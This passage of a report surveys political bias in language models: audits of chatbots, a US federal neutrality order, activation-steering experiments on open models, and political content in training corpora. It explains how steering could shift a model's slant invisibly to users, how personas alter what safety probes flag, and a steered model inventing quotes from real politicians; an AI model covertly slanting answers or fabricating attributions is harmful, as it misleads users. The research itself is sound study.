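The comparison between companies is also uneven. Claude ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, although GPT-5's even-handedness judgments matched Sonnet's 92% of the time on a subsample.

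Anthropic uses both training and the system prompt to make Claude even-handed. In training, it rewards Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Companies that use Claude through the API may configure it to reflect other values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since February 2025, and in June 2026 a spokesperson said it tests for bias before every launch.

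Elon Musk has promoted Grok as "truth-seeking" and opposed to "woke" AI. According to Moa Johansson, one of the Chalmers researchers, Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views. Test results only partly fit that aim. In the Washington Post test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. The Decoder suggests that somebody deliberately changed Grok's output on transgender rights, because its wholly right-leaning answer matched Musk's position, but one matching answer is weak evidence. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a test by Forum AI in which Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left.

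Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, shows a clearer mismatch between marketing and output. Gab advertises it as built on Christian values and conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. One possible reason is that the newspaper used its own system prompt, so it could have missed any conservative slant that comes from instructions in Gab's app.

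### The federal neutrality rule

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers language models that federal agencies buy, so it does not directly regulate chatbots sold to the public. The order requires these models to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

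The exception permits steering on request, so an official who asks for the conservative case against a regulation can receive it. The ban on encoding judgments covers only intentional acts, so it would not obviously apply to a lean that a model picked up from its training data. Such a model might still fail the general requirement to be neutral.

The Office of Management and Budget put the order into practice on 11 December 2025 with a memorandum, the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). According to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or its data, resources for users and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies may also ask about training, evaluations and changes made by third parties. Agencies had until 11 March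 2026 to update their procurement policies and add the requirements to new and existing contracts, so the terms should now apply across federal purchasing.

Enforcing rules on a model's outputs is harder than requiring paperwork. Lawfare points out that the outputs are partly random, so they are difficult to hold to a fixed standard. An agency would also have to choose a test, and the same model can look balanced on one test and slanted on another.

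### Neutral defaults and personalised answers

One argument for a neutral default is that users seem to want it. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed AI answers to 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. A neutral default also leaves users free to ask for something else. In the Swedish study, models followed explicit instructions to support a proposal in 83–93% of texts and to oppose one in 97–99%.

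The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* describes a trade-off between responding to what users say about themselves and staying neutral about the election. Sarah Cen, who worked on the study, told Fortune (2025) that a chatbot might do better to start with a fairly generic political answer and let the conversation shape what follows. The user then knows which request changed the answer.

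Critics reply that no position is neutral. Schaul summarises a common scholarly view that even the middle ground tends to benefit the stronger side. Gemini gave both sides even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and no other model offered an argument in favour. The Decoder objects that on some topics a right-leaning answer would contradict scientific consensus, so giving both sides equal space would misinform users. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and polarisation, considers neutrality only one value among several and is more concerned about possible harm to vulnerable people.

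Given these objections, a developer has to choose a definition of neutrality and defend it. But whichever definition the developer chooses, a model that by default omits the opposing argument in 80% of its answers gives users less information for forming their own views than one that omits it in 7%.

Personalisation removes the need to find a single neutral answer, but it can hide the slant it introduces. Users know an answer is partisan when they ask for a Republican's view, but they may not when the chatbot has inferred their party from old conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns of this risk with ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. The Princeton judges could compare four answers side by side, but an ordinary user sees only one, which makes a difference in emphasis hard to notice.

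Trust in chatbots could make the problem worse. The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes interviews with 20 people who preferred AI to visiting news publishers, partly because they thought it was less biased. It also quotes Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths warning that flattering answers can create a feedback loop in which users grow more and more confident. The midterm audit measured the slant of ChatGPT's answers but not their effect on participants' opinions or votes, so it can't show whether such a loop occurs.

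## Steering by changing the model's internal activations

Unlike a persona, which works through the prompt, activation steering changes the numbers that a model computes while generating text. This requires access to the model's internals, so researchers have mostly tested it on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't apply it, but the companies that run those services could, and nothing in the prompt would reveal it.

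### Activations and attention heads

A model converts each token, a fragment of text, into a long list of numbers. It passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with every prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

Each layer contains attention heads, units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, in "The senator opposed the bill because she", a head might carry information about the senator to the word "she". Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers.

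Those 128 numbers locate a point in 128-dimensional space. If conservative text tends to produce points on one side and liberal text on the other, the line from one side to the other is a political direction. A linear probe can find such a direction. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict a label, such as a politician's ideology.

### From voting records to a steering direction

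*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) developed the method that several later studies adapt. Its labels are DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress, placing legislators who vote alike close together. The first dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The method has four steps:

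1. The researchers wrote a prompt for each of 552 politicians associated with the 2019–2021 Congress, including the president. It asked for a statement by the politician and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations of every head at that point, before the model had written anything.
2. For each head, they fitted a probe that predicts the politician's score as θ·x, where x is the head's activation and θ is the list of weights. The fitting minimises Σ(y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖², where y is the real score. The second term penalises large weights, so that the probe is less likely to memorise its few hundred examples.
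3. They ranked the heads by how well their probes predicted the scores of politicians left out of the fitting.
4. While the model wrote, they changed the activations of the K best heads at every token:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here σ is the typical spread of the head's activations and α is the strength of the steering. A positive α pushes toward conservative text and a negative α toward liberal text.

In a made-up example where a head's activation has only two numbers, if x is (1, 2) and θ is (0.2, −0.1), the probe outputs 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, a centrist score. With σ = 0.5 and α = 10, the formula adds (1, −0.5) to the activation, which becomes (2, 1.5). The probe then outputs 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, a moderately conservative score.

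Kim and colleagues tested three models. All the figures below are correlations, and the first three columns compare the probes' predictions with real scores.

| Model | Best single head | Average of 32 heads | News outlets | Steering strength and slant of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.607 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 | 0.396 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 | 0.381 |

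With the politicians' scores shuffled, the best probes reached only about 0.15. But the politicians' parties account for much of the accuracy. If the two parties were equal in size and every Republican scored to the right of every Democrat, a probe that always recognised the party but ordered its members at random would still reach a rank correlation of 0.75. Under the same assumptions, a result of 0.87 implies a correlation of only about 0.5 within each party. The probes therefore seem to capture some of the difference between moderates and radicals, but less than the overall figures suggest.

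The models may also have memorised the scores, which are public. To check for this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts naming 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72–0.80 with slant ratings from a politically balanced panel of analysts. The probes had therefore learned something more general than a list of legislators, although the models' training data may also have included descriptions of the slant of outlets such as Fox News.

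### How far the text moved

The researchers tested steering by having the models write 1,134 short statements on nine issues, with α between −30 and 30 and K between 16 and 96. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement on a seven-point scale. Ten people with a balanced mix of party loyalties also rated 21 of the statements, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

Larger values of α made the text more conservative in all three models, and changing more heads strengthened the effect. The correlations in the table's last column come from the runs that changed 64 or more heads. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and least reliably on free speech and trust in science.

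Steering also worked on events that took place after Llama 2's training data ended. When given a neutral summary of a law promoting nuclear power, the model's output supported the law whether researchers steered it left or right. The left-steered output emphasised climate change and marginalised communities, while the right-steered output emphasised independence from Russia and China.

Strong steering often makes the text incoherent. Beyond α = 30 in either direction, GPT-4o rated fewer than 40% of the outputs as coherent in every model, and some outputs repeated a phrase over and over. Weaker steering can produce grammatical text that contradicts itself. At α = 20, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry a person of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be defined as between a man and a woman.

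### Bias detection, voting and rewriting

A direction that changes the slant of an essay may not affect other political tasks. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) used Kim and colleagues' method to steer Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three such tasks.

In the first, the models judged whether 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o mini had written the statements in the voices of 40 members of Congress. When Zhang steered Llama 2 to the left, it labelled most of the statements conservative, and when steered to the right, it labelled them overwhelmingly liberal. The model behaved as if it measured bias from its own position. A lean in a model could therefore distort the results when people use it to detect slanted text.

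Qwen mostly followed the same pattern, but Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal when steered to the left. Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 does not separate holding a view from recognising it. The effect may instead be unstable, since it reversed in both Llama 3.1 and Qwen when Zhang changed only the number of heads. The correlations between steering strength and labels reach 0.99, but each one compares just seven averages and measures how consistently the labels moved, not how far.

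In the second task, the models played a liberal or a conservative choosing between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The liberal persona almost always chose Biden, regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, steering Llama 2 to the right made it choose Biden more often. The steering direction may have little to do with choosing a candidate, or post-training may have made the models respond cautiously about elections. An explicit persona may also fix the model's position so firmly that steering adds little.

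The last task was to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. Steering Llama 2 to the left added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to the rewrites. Steering it to the right made them more conservative but often less fluent.

### Other languages and countries

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether a steering direction found in English works in other languages. They averaged each attention head's activations over 1,280 liberal texts and over 1,280 conservative ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction instead of the probe's weights. They then steered 256 heads of Llama 3.1 8B during the Political Compass Test, which they ran in five languages with 11 wordings of the instructions.

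In English, the answers shifted the requested way under all 11 wordings. The English direction also shifted answers in the other four languages, but it made many answers unusable in some of them. The table gives the average number of unusable answers to the 62 propositions at a strength of 25. This strength isn't comparable to those in Kim and colleagues' study, which uses a different scale.

| Language | Unsteered | Steered toward conservative | Steered toward liberal |
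|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

When the researchers steered the Turkish answers to the left, more than half of them were unusable. The resulting compass position is based only on the minority of propositions the model still answered, so it is weak evidence of a change in ideology.

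The American scale also transfers unevenly to other countries' politics. Kim and colleagues applied their probes to prompts naming 411 parties around the world and compared the predictions with scores from the Manifesto Project, which places parties on a left–right scale. The correlation was 0.53 overall and above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Each country has only a few parties, so the national figures are imprecise. Still, a direction fitted to votes in Congress predicts party positions poorly in countries where parties don't divide along American lines.

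### Whether refusals show a lack of ability

Some models refuse to answer when researchers steer them toward a view. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) argue that such refusals can reveal a shallow understanding of politics. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B on 126 yes-or-no questions, using 874 others to calculate steering directions.

Gemma's probability of giving the liberal answer ranged from 45% to nearly 100%, depending on the layer and direction of the steering. Llama's stayed between 80% and 96%. With stronger steering to the right, Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama mostly gave more refusals.

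To explain the difference, Kabir and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to tax policy or to legal language. The test questions activated 18,458 features in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. On average, each question activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. GPT-4o mini judged Gemma's features more coherent and more political, based on descriptions of them. The researchers conclude that Llama refuses because it lacks the concepts to argue a conservative case.

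The feature counts don't establish this. They include every feature that a political question activated, and many of those may have nothing to do with politics. The two autoencoders came from different projects, and Llama's was built for the base model, but the experiment used the post-trained version. With only two models, any other difference between them could also explain the refusals.

Gurgurov and colleagues' results also count against the explanation that Llama refuses because it lacks the relevant concepts. They steered the same Llama model toward conservative answers on the English compass test, and all its answers were usable at the three strengths they tried, so Llama can give conservative answers in at least one format. In Kabir and colleagues' tests, its refusals were concentrated on socially disputed topics, a pattern that safety training would also produce. A better test would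 compare Llama before and after post-training. If the base model argued the conservative case competently, a lack of concepts could not explain the refusals.

### Directions that a model doesn't use

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that it affects what the model writes. Kim and colleagues found many heads in Llama 2's later layers whose activations predicted ideology well, including one in layer 26 with a correlation of 0.84. Yet when they steered only layers 22 to 32, the slant of the text hardly changed, and its correlation with steering strength was −0.02. Steering the earlier layers gave a correlation of 0.54. The output may be largely determined before the later layers.

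Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a similar gap using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked to name the author's party, Llama 3.1 8B was right 64.4% of the time. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, a probe on layer 18 ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. A simple cut-off on the probe's scores would probably classify more than 80% of the tweets correctly, so the model left much of the information in its activations unused when it answered.

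Tam then steered the model along the probe's direction while it completed 150 political sentences. Some completions took opposite positions depending on the direction. Given "Medicare for All would", the model predicted a more equitable system when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. But Tam gives only examples, with no success rate. In two of the five political examples printed, the right-steered completion is no more conservative than the left-steered one. One of these right-steered completions cites medical charities that oppose repealing Obamacare.

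The most worrying side effect was that the steered model made up statements and attributed them to real people with suitable politics, such as a Republican congressman's estimate of a 20–30% tax increase. Such claims are harder to spot than garbled text. Steering also changed the answers to some questions that weren't explicitly political. Asked where to move in the United States, the model recommended Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on buying a car changed little.

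### Whether ideology is a single line

Kim and colleagues call the representation of ideology linear because more flexible probes barely improved on linear ones. For Llama 2, the best correlation was 0.855 with a flexible probe and 0.854 with a linear one. This supports the narrow claim that a linear probe is enough to predict DW-NOMINATE scores. It can't show that a model represents ideology along only one direction, because a probe fitted to a one-dimensional score can return only one direction.

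Zhang's and Tam's results both suggest that there is more than one political direction. In Zhang's, steering that changed how a model judged bias did not reliably change its votes. After Tam removed the partisan direction, the model still gave a conservative completion to "Medicare for All would" and a liberal one to "Repealing Obamacare would". The remaining slant may lie in other directions, or later layers may have restored it. Tam also broke the activations at layer 18 into features and found several narrower partisan themes, such as voting rights on the Democratic side, and immigration enforcement and the tax authority on the Republican side. The single direction seems to summarize many such themes.

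Tam also argues, less convincingly, that partisanship has several dimensions. The line between the average Republican and Democratic activations separated the tweets far less well than the probe did (0.715 against 0.945, where 0.5 is guessing), which Tam says suggests that one dimension isn't enough. However, the probe also uses a single direction. It can do better because fitting reduces the weight of activations that vary for unrelated reasons, such as a tweet's subject.

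A linear account fits some of the behaviour personas produce. Bućan and colleagues point out that if a persona pushes activations past the range the model has learned, a more extreme persona should add little to the effect or even reverse it. They observed such reversals, but say they can't identify the mechanism from their data.

The prompt can also change what the political direction means. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) placed 9,493 common words on 33 scales inside Llama 3.1 8B, including liberal–conservative and good–bad. Without a system prompt, a word's positions on those two scales were unrelated (correlation 0.02). When the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75). With a conservative Republican persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" instead (0.79). The differences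 between the two personas were similar across eight models of up to 70 billion parameters.

These changes alter the effects of steering. Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one scale and measured how its ratings of words changed on another. When the model was using the conservative persona, these spillovers correlated at 0.74 with the scales' alignment under that persona, but only at 0.57 with their alignment under the liberal persona. A steering direction tested under a default prompt may therefore have different side effects once a user adds a persona.

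The same problem affects probes that monitor a model. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes to recognise morally acceptable actions, using uncontroversial examples and no persona. They then gave the model a liberal or conservative persona and applied the probes to actions that conservatives typically endorse. The median probability that a probe assigned to such an action being acceptable was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

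### Political directions and other attributes

In 2025, Cintas and colleagues reported that liberal and conservative personas are easier to separate in a model's activations than competing ethical outlooks, mostly in the last third of the layers. Kim and colleagues' steering had almost no effect in roughly the same part of Llama 2. An attribute that is easy to separate in some layers may therefore still be hard to steer there.

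Kozlowski and colleagues' results allow a limited comparison between ideology and gender. Of the 33 scales, liberal–conservative had by far the largest change in its relationships with the others between the two personas. The next three were feminine–masculine, collective–individual and soft–hard. Under the liberal persona, "feminine" was weakly associated with "us" and other positive terms, while under the conservative persona, "masculine" was weakly associated with "strong" and "good". The comparison is biased towards ideology because both personas named an ideology and a party but neither named a gender.

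None of these experiments fits comparable directions for race or religion. Zhang (2025) recommends research on how ideology interacts with other social dimensions but doesn't test it. Zhang's master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), provides some indirect evidence. It uses a direction fitted to politicians' names to score 25,000 stock photographs in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes text and images. Diverse crowds and Pride symbols scored as liberal, while cowboys and rural landscapes scored as conservative.

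On 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the image scores correlated at 0.54 with DW-NOMINATE. Zhang acknowledges that the model may have recognised some of the faces. The scores could also reflect sex or race, since most of the women and most of the non-white members of that Congress were Democrats. Comparing men with women, and white with non-white members, within each party would show how much those traits affect the scores.

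## What political content training corpora contain

Every steering method starts from a model's default lean, which likely comes in part from the text in its training corpus. The companies behind the most popular chatbots disclose little about their training data, so the evidence comes from open corpora such as Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models.

### How developers assemble a corpus

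Most large corpora begin with web pages collected by crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page. These pages usually come from Common Crawl, a public archive. Developers then sort the pages by language, remove unwanted text and decide how much of each source to use.

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe these steps for a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages:

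1. They gathered text from existing web collections that were already sorted by language.
2. They removed whole sites, including those on blocklists, those with pornographic keywords in their addresses and those with more than four subdomains, which are mostly spam.
3. They removed repeated text. A program compared each paragraph's five-word sequences with those it had already seen, and dropped a document if more than half of its paragraphs were largely repeats.
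4. They applied simple counts to find poor-quality text, rejecting documents with fewer than 50 words or too many digits or capital letters.
5. They repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times and varied the mix of languages over the course of training.

These rules aren't political, but most of them can change the political balance. If a newspaper chain publishes one editorial on 50 sites, removing duplicates reduces the editorial's weight. The way a developer mixes sources can have as large an effect. Suppose news pages supply 800 left-leaning and 200 right-leaning documents, and forums supply 300 of each. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 2.2. If the developer uses the forum text twice, the ratio falls to 1.75, although the documents are the same.

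### Whose writing reaches the corpus

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away using robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, though the major AI companies have said they respect these files. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that scores outlets on politics and accuracy. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

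The effect on political balance is less clear. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) studied 8,082 news sites and found that centrist and centre-left outlets made up 52% of the sample but 75–92% of the sites blocking each AI platform. As a result, the pool of sites open to ChatGPT shifted right. However, the study covered crawlers that fetch pages for AI search, not those that collect training data.

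Among the largest news sites, those that block AI training crawlers vary in political leaning, and so do those that allow them. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a survey of almost 100 leading British and American news sites, 79% of which blocked at least one training crawler. The BBC, the *New York Times*, the *Daily Mail*, the *Telegraph* and the *New York Post* blocked every crawler in the survey, while Fox News, GB News, the *Independent* and Politico allowed them all. According to Search Engine Journal, Common Crawl's was the most frequently blocked training crawler in the same survey, at 75%.

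A block affects only later visits. A corpus built from archived crawls still contains the articles that a newspaper left open in 2015, so its recent news may have a different balance from its older news. Blocking rates also vary by country. At the end of 2023, 79% of the most widely used news sites in the United States were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland, according to *How many news websites block AI crawlers*.

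A corpus counts documents, so a columnist with a thousand articles has a thousand times the weight of someone with one blog post, and the many people who never publish anything have none. Differences in the amount of text between languages make the imbalance worse. Bergmanis and colleagues used 397 billion tokens of English but had only 9.8 billion of Latvian and 0.01 billion of Latgalian, which is spoken in eastern Latvia. Repeating the Latvian text raised its total to 22.9 billion tokens, which gave the same writers more weight without adding new ones.

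### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

The most thorough count is by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, since revised), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They chose three open models whose training corpora do not overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. After setting aside code and mathematics, they drew a random sample of 200,000 documents from each of the four pre-training datasets, except Dolma 3, from which they drew 500,000. They also examined two post-training datasets for OLMo 3, one of example dialogues and one of preferred and rejected answers. They then removed non-English documents.

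Two language models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document received the other model's label. If one model labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it received Gemma's label. The neutral category includes non-political text, such as recipes and software manuals, as well as centrist or balanced political writing.

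| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

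Left-leaning documents are more common than right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance is largest in post-training. But documents with a clear lean make up only about 5.4% of the pre-training and 2.5% of the post-training data.

Some of the post-training imbalance may come from examples meant to make the model polite and safe. Common topics in that data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "harmful". An answer that declines to repeat a stereotype could count as left-leaning even if its writer had no political purpose.

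The classifier misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. On 2,923 news articles labelled by people, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it labelled most of the rest neutral. On 145 documents from Dolma, it found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Correcting only for missed documents would raise Dolma 3's ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents from 1.77 to 2.25 using the news article rates, or to about 1.9 using the Dolma rates.

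Errors on neutral documents could matter as much, because about 95% of the pre-training text is neutral. If the classifier labelled 1% of those documents as political, the mislabelled documents would make up about a sixth of everything it labelled political in Dolma 3. The 145 Dolma documents included no neutral ones, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens or which side the errors favour. The classifier's instructions also define the two sides in American terms, giving "estate tax" as a left-leaning phrase and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. An article about Indian or British politics may not fit either description.

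As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at where pages came from, using 94 of the most visited American news outlets. They classed each outlet as left-leaning or right-leaning based on which kind of article people had found there more often. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80–86% of the matching documents in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

This agrees with the classifier on the direction of the imbalance, but it is weaker support than it seems because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning by this rule. A corpus with the same number of pages from every outlet would give almost the same result. The check suggests that these corpora have roughly the same political mix as large American news sites, as the annotators judged them, and offers little evidence that crawling or filtering favoured the left.

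Dolmino 3, the smaller of the two OLMo 3 pre-training datasets, is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3. Pages from the 94 outlets make up 1.29% of Dolma 3 and 0.12% of Dolmino 3, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content is nearly the same in both. Strict quality filtering can apparently remove most of the text from leading news outlets while leaving the overall political balance almost unchanged.

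### Positions on particular issues

A left-leaning document could be about anything from climate change to policing, so Ceron and colleagues also measured positions on eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. The score for a dataset is

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

It runs from −1, when every document with a position opposes the policy, to +1, when they all support it. For RefinedWeb, the counts give these scores:

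| Policy | Supporting | Opposing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
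| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The corpus leans left on all eight issues, but only slightly on migration and law and order. The other datasets also lean left on every issue. The law-and-order scores are also the least reliable, since the classifier's precision against human labels was 69% on that issue, compared with 86% on migration.

The researchers then measured the models' own positions with the 239 voting-advice statements from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, collecting 2,160 answers to each. They correlated each model's positions on the eight issues with those of its training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 across models. It was 0.92 between the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma 3, 0.96 between the version trained on example dialogues and that dialogue data, and 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. Pythia often failed to give a usable answer, and its correlation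 of 0.66 with The Pile was not statistically significant.

The high correlation for the OLMo 3 base model is the most informative result because it shows that the pattern was present before post-training. But Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not establish that the data caused the models' positions. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

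The corpora are also too similar for researchers to tell which one a model learned from. The scores of the four pre-training datasets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match Pythia's corpus about as well as its own. A correlation also compares only the pattern across issues, so it would still be perfect if a model took the same side as its corpus on every issue but was twice as extreme. To establish cause, researchers have to change the training text and observe what happens to the model, as several experiments have done.

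### Three meanings of a biased corpus

Ceron and colleagues measured one kind of bias, unequal numbers of documents on each side. A corpus can also be biased because it departs from public opinion or from the facts. If 80% of the documents about a policy support it, and so does 80% of the public, the counts are unequal but match public opinion. A corpus misrepresents the evidence if half of its documents about vaccines and autism claim that vaccines cause autism, even though the counts are equal.

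Equal counts are therefore not an obvious goal. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend them, noting that giving every opinion the same space would mean including defences of Nazism. They ask developers to document what their corpora contain, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source.

A second study of unequal counts, *From Data to Model in Bias* (Jaebeom You and colleagues, 2026), found a less uniform pattern across 15 political topics in C4, a filtered web corpus that Google used for several earlier models. A language model annotated the documents from several political perspectives, to make the annotations less dependent on any one of them. The researchers then used equivalence tests, which meant they needed positive evidence to call a topic balanced, not just the absence of a significant difference. C4 leaned clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion,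 but was fairly balanced on economic topics.

The economic result seems to conflict with RefinedWeb's score of −0.49 on free markets. One possible reason is that Ceron and colleagues' score ignores documents that take no position, so a few hundred one-sided documents can produce a strong score even if most writing on the subject is neutral. The studies also used different corpora and defined the economic issues differently. Both found a clear left lean on social issues, so that conclusion is better supported than one about economics.

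*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares training corpora with public opinion using a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 American respondents per case. In one case, the Court ruled that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

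The researchers searched five corpora for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection". Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the average rating as the corpus's position. Eight models then answered the survey questions 30 times each.

Two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.63 and 0.57. These models and GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma and two similar corpora than with the public, Democrats or Republicans. Llama 3 70B, however, correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its undisclosed training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public.

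For some models, then, web documents predict political answers better than polls do. However, Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the models tested. Its ratings of 80 documents had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, so some of its ratings may be wrong. If it interpreted ambiguous documents in line with its own answers, the corpora would look closer to the models than they are. GPT-4o's match with Dolma is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. The match may just be another sign that large web corpora resemble each other.

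None of these three studies checked whether the documents were true. The robots.txt figures suggest one way accuracy could decline. If reputable sites block crawlers and misinformation sites don't, recent crawls will contain a larger share of false claims, whatever their political balance. Political labels can't measure this. A classifier for political lean gives an article one label, even if the article combines facts, such as an accurate description of global warming, with a policy argument, such as a case for a carbon tax.

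### State media

Governments also publish a great deal of free text, which crawlers can easily collect. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. They matched the web addresses of known state outlets with pages in FineWeb, a large open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and its multilingual counterpart. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so an article can appear several times. Without repeats, the total would be 58 million.

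State media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls. Multiplying the two shares that Li and colleagues report gives the percentage of all pages in a language that come from controlled outlets:

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | All pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
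| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |

A language can have a high share of state media without having a high share of propaganda. In Māori and Nynorsk, the high share reflects the work of public broadcasters in languages with little other text online. The Uyghur figure may include American as well as Chinese outlets, because the 2025 ratings classify the US Agency for Global Media, which funds Radio Free Asia, as controlled. In Chinese, state media accounts for only 0.2% of pages because there is so much other text.

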